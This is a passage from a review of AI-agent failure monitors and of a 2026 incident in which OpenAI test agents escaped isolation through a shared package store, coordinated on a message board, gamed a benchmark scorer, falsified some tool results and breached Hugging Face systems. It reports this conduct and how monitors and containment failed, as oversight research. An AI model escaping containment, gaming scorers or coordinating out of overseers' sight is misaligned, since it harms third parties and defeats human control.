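Reading the models' internal activations didn't reveal failures earlier. In the first ten turns, the average within-task AUROC was about 0.51 for both models tested. For one of them, the test was sensitive enough to detect a true AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, so a weaker signal may exist.

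The study also found that a common way of testing monitors leaks information about a run's final length. Many evaluations stop each run at a fixed percentage of its length, such as 25%, and have the monitor make a prediction. That cutoff depends on when the run ends, which a live monitor can't know. A monitor called Automata scored 0.630 at the 25% mark but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that showed it a similar amount of the run. Predictions based on final length alone scored 0.614.

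### What changes for deployment

To test how useful these predictions are, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. Knowing which tasks were promising helped a lot. With two million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks with a good chance of success for the tokens they needed solved 162 tasks, while one that took all tasks in turn solved 53.

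Stopping unpromising runs after five turns didn't help. On a second model's runs, adding such a monitor to the better policy changed the result by between −4.2 and −0.6 tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero. With simulated monitors of known quality, stopping runs began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84–0.93. The actual early monitors reached 0.50–0.55.

These thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens by ending runs. An operator who wants to prevent a harmful payment might accept a weaker monitor, particularly if an alarm only triggers a quick review. The late signal also helps explain why FailFast–RestartSmart could save tokens where these monitors couldn't. That system ignores alarms during the first 20 steps, and its training includes pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task.

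### Uncertainty and path switching

An agent's uncertainty might give an earlier warning than its visible behaviour. *Last Step Matters* tests this on long research tasks. Each run has a single agent that searches the web and opens pages, so the paper does not test interaction between agents. Five open models attempted 646 difficult questions eight times each.

The researchers tested three kinds of signal. The first was the agent's confidence, which it stated at every step as a number from 0 to 100. The second was four measures, including perplexity and entropy, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The third was disagreement among the eight attempts, which can be measured only after they finish.

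At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals worked no better than stated confidence alone.

The paper's explanation is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and then combined the two clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during these searches and rose sharply to 85% once it opened a page about the right man. The early confidence scores came from searches the agent later dropped, so they were a poor guide to the final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87%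 of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 switches per run.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For one model on BrowseComp, the researchers divided the questions into easy, medium and hard. In all three groups, the AUROC of confidence rose from between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch to between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it, so differences in difficulty don't explain the pattern. But the last switch can be identified only in hindsight, and the steps after it tend to fall near the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of switching from the effect of being nearly finished.

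Another doubt is that the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to produce useful information, not whether the final answer would be correct. The researchers also tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and found the same late rise.

Early prediction worked better where agents switched less. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes, stated confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second language model that looked for patterns in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated failed searches, had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. This result is mildly encouraging for monitors that track behaviour, but the score pools questions of different difficulty, and hard questions probably produce more failed searches whether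 or not the agent eventually succeeds.

### How run length can pass for a warning

Run length can look like a sign of failure when tasks differ in difficulty, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that every coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14–112%. But on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

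Simple counts can outperform structural monitors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for failures that produced no error message in 660 customer-service runs. Predicting failure from the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. A detector of repeated cycles scored 0.670, and a detector of unusual graphs scored 0.619. In most of the failures the agent stopped too early, so there was often no repetition to detect. The researchers' own detector, which compares the model's internal activations with those from successful runs, scored 0.787, but only 0.679 after they removed the part of the score that length could predict.

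JEONSEWON, a practitioner, ran into the same problem with recorded multi-agent runs in *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed* (June 2026). Before looking at any results, JEONSEWON fixed the signals, the data split and a passing AUROC of 0.80. The main signal was novelty decay, the rate at which new steps stop adding new information, which JEONSEWON expected to rise before a team got stuck.

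The AUROC was about 0.46. Each run's score was the highest value at any step, and these scores had a correlation of 0.86 with run length. A longer run has more chances to produce a high value. If each step has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, 40% of ten-step runs will cross it at least once, and so will 87% of forty-step runs.

JEONSEWON then used each run's average instead of its maximum. The correlation with length fell to −0.27, and the AUROC fell to 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Successful runs showed more novelty decay than failed ones, because a team that is finishing its work also stops producing new information. Li and colleagues' warning has the same ambiguity, since they issued it when a team stopped finding new information. JEONSEWON now prefers to check whether a step repeats something the team already has, as George and colleagues did.

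This is one blog post about one signal, and the data were poor. A language model had supplied the success and failure labels, which differed from human labels in about a third of the cases that people had checked. Random labelling errors would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and might hide a weak signal. Only one of the seven agent frameworks logged which agents had messaged each other, so JEONSEWON couldn't properly test a second signal based on loops in the interaction graph. The result counts against novelty decay but is little evidence about monitors that measure influence between agents.

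### How the interaction monitors fare

The tests of SCCAL and CASPIAN leave most of these shortcuts open.

| Control | SCCAL | CASPIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and healthy runs of the same task | Not reported | Possible on one benchmark, but scores are pooled |
| Equal length | Not reported | Not reported |
| Natural failures | Partly | No |
| Alarms counted over the whole run | No, early alarms don't count | Not for the live alarm |

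Venkatesh and colleagues could have compared each attacked run with a healthy run of the same task, which would show how much of CASPIAN's performance doesn't depend on the type of task. In the ACIArena benchmark, all 258 attack scenarios build on 69 tasks that also ran without an attack. Each coding task appears with six attacks and each maths task with only two, so a monitor that only distinguished code from maths would have an AUROC of 0.63. Two of the three attack categories use only coding tasks, and if the researchers compared these attacks with all 69 healthy tasks, that monitor would score 0.78. CASPIAN scored 0.86–0.95 in those categories, so the type of task can't explain its whole result.

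Run length is a bigger concern for CASPIAN, because its AUROC uses the strongest sign of a cascade anywhere in the run. The same kind of maximum gave misleading results in JEONSEWON. On the TAMAS benchmark, rounds also took longer in successful attacks (18.6 seconds on average) than in healthy runs (12.8 seconds). CASPIAN's inputs include response times and the amount of output, so a baseline that used only response time would have been a useful comparison.

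SCCAL's score adds up errors over all agents and links. A team of 12 agents has up to 132 one-way links and a team of 15 has up to 210, so larger teams will tend to score higher even when nothing is wrong. Luo and colleagues don't report whether their healthy and risky runs had teams of the same size.

The researchers caused the "natural" failures without attacking the system, by limiting the agents' memory, delaying replies, rewording messages or overloading roles. SCCAL might therefore have detected this added stress instead of the coming failure. Teams that succeeded under the same stress would be a better comparison.

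### Controls for a convincing test

A test that closed these gaps would need four controls:

1. **Same task.** The researchers repeat each task with the same agents until some runs succeed and some fail, and compare only runs of the same task. This is expensive for rare cascades. If one run in 1,000 fails, ten attempts at a task have only a 1% chance of including a failure, so the test needs tasks on which teams fail fairly often.
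2. **Matched length.** The monitor makes its prediction after the same number of rounds in every run, and competes with a program that only counts rounds and messages. A live monitor may use length too, but it should do better than a counter.
3. **Natural failures.** These get their own results, separate from attacks. Where researchers do inject an error, each healthy run receives a harmless message in the same round, so that the monitor can't succeed by noticing an interruption.
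4. **Alarms over the whole run.** An alarm before the fault enters counts as false, even if the run later fails.

Measuring lead time in natural failures also requires knowing when the failure happened. Shen and colleagues determined this without asking a judge. They restarted their coding agent many times from points throughout a failed run and measured how often it still succeeded. They counted a run as past its point of no return once they could be confident that the chance of success was below 15% and stayed there. They found such a point in all 47 failed runs they studied.

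Labels from language models were a poor substitute. At 64 of 95 steps that language-model judges had marked as the first mistake, the agent's chance of success didn't fall, and two recent judges found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

The method took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and about a quarter of the runs couldn't be reconstructed exactly. To use it on a team of agents, researchers would also have to restore every agent's context, the shared memory and the files to the same moment.

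## A real incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environments and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The failure arose naturally, without a planted attack or false message, and involved far more agents than any of the experiments on monitoring. It left a dated record of which warning signs appeared, who noticed them, and what those people did.

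Most of that record comes from two investigations published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report on the events and its own response. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading. They warn that these agents made mistakes, so the investigation's counts are best treated as estimates.

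### From a note to an attack

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and, in most cases, without internet access. But all of them could reach Artifactory, a shared store from which they installed software packages.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. They used credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't have to break in to create this first message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

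A month later, agents were using the board during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 27, a security tool flagged a systematic search of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the search to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

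The agents overloaded the store, and it failed late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, switched to a fresh copy with tighter access, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The old messages were gone, but agents started new boards the next day. The most important one received its first message at about 23:00 UTC on July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, not counting files.

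On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board. Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11 and began running commands there that afternoon. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents suddenly stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

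About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR concludes that they focused mainly on finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less on stealing answers.

### What people saw, and what they did

The table groups the signals by subject. The last column shows the time to the breach, defined here as the first release of confidential data from Hugging Face, at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

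| Date | Signal | Kind | Who saw it | Response | Time to breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents leave notes for each other | Interaction | An internal team, around May 26 | None reported | 46 days before |
| June 27 | Search for open network connections | Infrastructure, then traced to interaction | Security tool, on-call responders | Investigation, but the run continued | 14 days before |
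| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity brings down the store | Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, incident responders | Rebuilt store, tighter access | About 6 days before |
| July 8 | New board attracts over 50 agents within hours | Interaction | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | 2 days before |
| July 11–13 | Agents take data and run commands at Hugging Face | Content, because the actions were plainly forbidden | Hugging Face | Ended the agents' access on July 13 | The breach itself |
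| July 19 | Unusual identity-related requests in OpenAI's own systems | Infrastructure | Security tool | OpenAI began stopping the runs within six hours | 8 days after |

Staff had noticed three of these signals before the breach, so detection was only part of the problem. People elsewhere in the company had seen the message board in May and again in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July, or what communication between the agents meant.

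This may explain why the repair in July failed. Responders treated the outage as a security problem in one piece of software. They closed the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. But the agents still shared a store, and many still had tasks they couldn't solve, so they soon found another way to exchange notes.

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came eight days after the Hugging Face breach. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and staff didn't connect it to the earlier attack until July 20. By then, Hugging Face had publicly announced that someone had broken into its systems.

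### Contact was already a violation

In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about a task it considered impossible. On its own, the message looks like an ordinary request for help. METR sorted the messages by topic and found that most of those from the first hours were about valid solutions to the agents' tasks, but by July 10 the majority were about ways to trick the scorer.

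A content filter could have caught a problem earlier than these averages suggest. Within an hour of the first message, an agent proposed a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. A filter that had access to the whole board and the rules of the test could have flagged this proposal. A filter that looked for talk of hacking would have been much less useful, because hacking was the assignment. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' outputs in ExploitGym as unsafe, but those safeguards might also flag an agent doing what the test required.

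OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so any contact between them was abnormal, regardless of content. Under a rule that forbade contact, the first note would have been an explicit violation. An alarm at the first message on the main board would have come about 54 hours before the breach, and an alarm at the first note in May about 60 days before it. Because the permitted number of messages was zero, neither alarm would have required measuring the network's curvature or the strength of influence, or a training set of healthy runs.

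The rule would still have needed someone to monitor the store. An interaction graph built from OpenAI's planned links would have shown the agents as unconnected, and CASPIAN discards any contact outside the planned links.

The store itself contained plenty of evidence that agents were trying to cheat. On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of the store that held the main board. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to the board. From a sample of the others, METR estimates that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. Most of the rest were traces of attempts to cheat.

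Several details would have complicated the rule in practice. An agent that installs a package leaves a trace that other agents can notice, so the rule would have had to separate deliberate messages from by-products of normal work. Until early July, many agents also shared one set of credentials, which would have made it harder to tell from the store's access records which agent had written what. Agents also sometimes exchanged files through outside services, although METR believes only a small share of their communication took place there.

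The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes the same kind of contact in other settings. The incidents, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, include cases in which models communicated across training environments that were meant to stay separate. But a company can't ban contact between agents that have to work together, such as a planning agent and a purchasing agent, so it needs another way to tell a healthy exchange from a cascading failure.

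### What an interaction monitor might have added

The agents' behaviour changed most sharply on July 11. Among the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part in it rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. A monitor that tracked how many agents were working on the same thing would almost certainly have detected this rise.

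However, the change came too late to prevent the breach. Participation began to climb rapidly at around 06:00 UTC, more than an hour after the first confidential data had left Hugging Face's systems. An alarm at 06:00 would still have come about ten hours before the more serious stage, when the first commands ran on those systems at 16:07.

METR reconstructed who wrote and who read many of the important messages, but it did not test an interaction monitor on the records. A researcher with access could use the reconstruction to estimate influence between agents and see whether it changed before July 11. Raw counts of entries would be misleading, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. These pieces made up about 87% of the board's 1.2 million entries, so a monitor that counted entries would mainly have measured file transfers.

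On July 9, a single agent with a large remaining budget sent roughly 20% of all assignments on the board. By July 11, its share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from this agent, directly or through others. A monitor that looked for a dominant sender might have flagged this agent on July 9. But the agent wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping it might not have prevented the breach.

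### The role of unsolved tasks

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, they appeared there about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47.

Some of these tasks probably can't be solved as intended. The test requires an agent to exploit one particular weakness in a program, and that weakness may not be enough to reach the goal. ExploitGym estimates that it is not enough in 30–40% of the target programs, which is more than the share of tasks that no model has solved. One possible explanation is that models got some correct answers by other routes, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

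An agent with an impossible task had a reason to search its surroundings, and the agents in this test rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find and use the board. One agent started the main board after concluding that its task was impossible.

In the tests of failure predictors, differences in task difficulty made monitors look better than they were. In this incident, difficulty was useful information, and OpenAI could have known much of it before the test began. An operator can list the tasks that no model has solved and watch runs on those tasks more closely, or let an agent report that a task seems impossible and stop. Removing every unsolved task would be worse, because some may be solvable but too hard for current models, and a test of maximum ability needs such tasks.

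Task difficulty would have been a poor warning sign for individual agents, though. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them, and only about 1,200 used the main board. If it launched 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 board users came from this group, nearly three quarters of the group would never have used the board.

### Why the board's growth is not a contagion rate

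The main board had 53 active agents after three hours and 76 after six, and about 1,200 had used it by July 13. These counts don't necessarily show contagion, although Wu and colleagues developed their account of spreading unsafe plans in response to these incidents. If the counts did show contagion, the behaviour would have spread very quickly for three hours, slowed sharply, and later sped up again.

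However, the number of agents that could join kept changing. OpenAI launched the agents in batches, and many more joined the board after new batches started on July 10 and 11. If one agent in 20 found the board by itself soon after starting, a batch of 1,000 agents would supply 50 users, and a later batch of 4,000 would supply 200 more. The board would grow fivefold without any agent recruiting another.

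Agents sometimes came up with the same idea independently. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes the second had not copied the first. This is unsurprising, since most of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during the model's training, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one of the model's training runs, serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, became much more frequent over time. Some agents may therefore have been ready to use a message board before they read anything on it.

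The end of the curve is just as hard to interpret. Activity dropped after many agents stopped at almost the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. In an epidemic model, this would look like a wave of recoveries, even if none of the agents had chosen to stop.

The rush to join the attack on July 11 is better evidence of influence, because it took place among agents that were already on the board. But a single announcement could reach hundreds of readers at once, so the speed doesn't show how many agents each participant recruited. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, so most already had a reason to join when the board gave them the opportunity. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division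 of labour.

Estimating a contagion rate would require the start time of every agent, the time it first saw the board, and a comparison with similar agents that never saw it. METR's data include only agents that used the board at some point, so researchers cannot calculate what share of the agents that saw the board joined.

One false belief in the records does resemble the cascades in the experiments. On July 8 and 9, the agents found a way to produce the expected answers, but they were convinced that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and finished. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways around the supposed check, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

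These agents had adopted a false claim, as Xie and colleagues define it, because their plans depended on the claim. Agents did pass it on, and the agent that started the board included it in a handover to its successor. But the claim originally came from the published paper on ExploitGym, which agents could read themselves. It is unclear from the records how many agents got the claim from each other.

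### OpenAI's tests in hindsight

OpenAI argues that content filters could have caught the incident early. It says its current monitor of agents' written reasoning, which it has greatly expanded since July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A second filter, a reviewer model, checks actions that require special permission before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on some of the recorded runs, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

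OpenAI later gave more detail on the reasoning monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

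The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. An outside reader was also essential because the agents didn't report each other. METR searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

The 30-hour figure depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on July 8. An alert half an hour later would have come about 76 hours before the breach, so the replay probably starts from a later event. If the alert would have come close to 30 hours before the breach, a rule against contact would have given warning almost a day earlier.

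A replay also can't show how the monitor would perform on an incident its developers haven't seen. OpenAI says hindsight helped it recognise this type of behaviour, and a monitor improved in this way should do well on the incident that prompted the improvements. The fairest test would be an incident that played no part in the monitor's development.

The claims also don't establish the monitor's false alarm rate. They concern runs that went wrong, and replaying only those runs can't measure how often the monitor would have paged staff about healthy runs.

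A replay also leaves out the people who receive the alert. In June, responders received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The action reviewer's ability to flag most of the dangerous actions is easily enough for an alarm, since one correct flag can start an investigation. It is much less reassuring if the reviewer has to block the actions. Suppose it blocks 90% of attempts and 20 agents independently try the same forbidden step. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and if the agents share a board, one success can be enough for all of them.

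Both filters also rely on accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent had falsified some tool results, although all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but a monitor that reads only an agent's transcript would be safer if it could also check that transcript against an independent source.

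The most basic problem in July was that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on the evaluations where the incident began. OpenAI acknowledged this, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news article on the expanded system. The article adds that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

Monitoring also worked in one live case. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The system detected the violation quickly but gave no warning before it happened. This is still stronger evidence than the replay, because the staff didn't know what was coming.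 In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### The new response rules

OpenAI has changed both how it detects problems and how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

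In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommends alerts that page an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Most of the new monitoring still judges content. Reviewer models read an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and pass suspicious cases to an investigating agent that can read the full history. For sensitive work, another stage compares the transcript with network records. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in the most advanced training runs, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

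If all these limits held, up to 90 minutes could pass between a suspicious act and a pause: 30 until the next check, 30 until the notification and 30 for the decision. That would have been fast enough in July, when the breach came 54 hours after the first message on the main board. It would not have stopped the agents from sharing ideas in the first hour.

OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation now cover interaction in a simple form. They include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, which amounts to the missing rule against contact. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of OpenAI's strongest models now regularly try to contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests whether the barrier holds before an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for a way around it.

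The pause rule would have made the biggest difference on June 27. By the end of their investigation, the responders knew that the alert was real and that agents were using the store as a message board. If the alert had counted as severe under the new rules, they would have had to pause the run two weeks before the breach.
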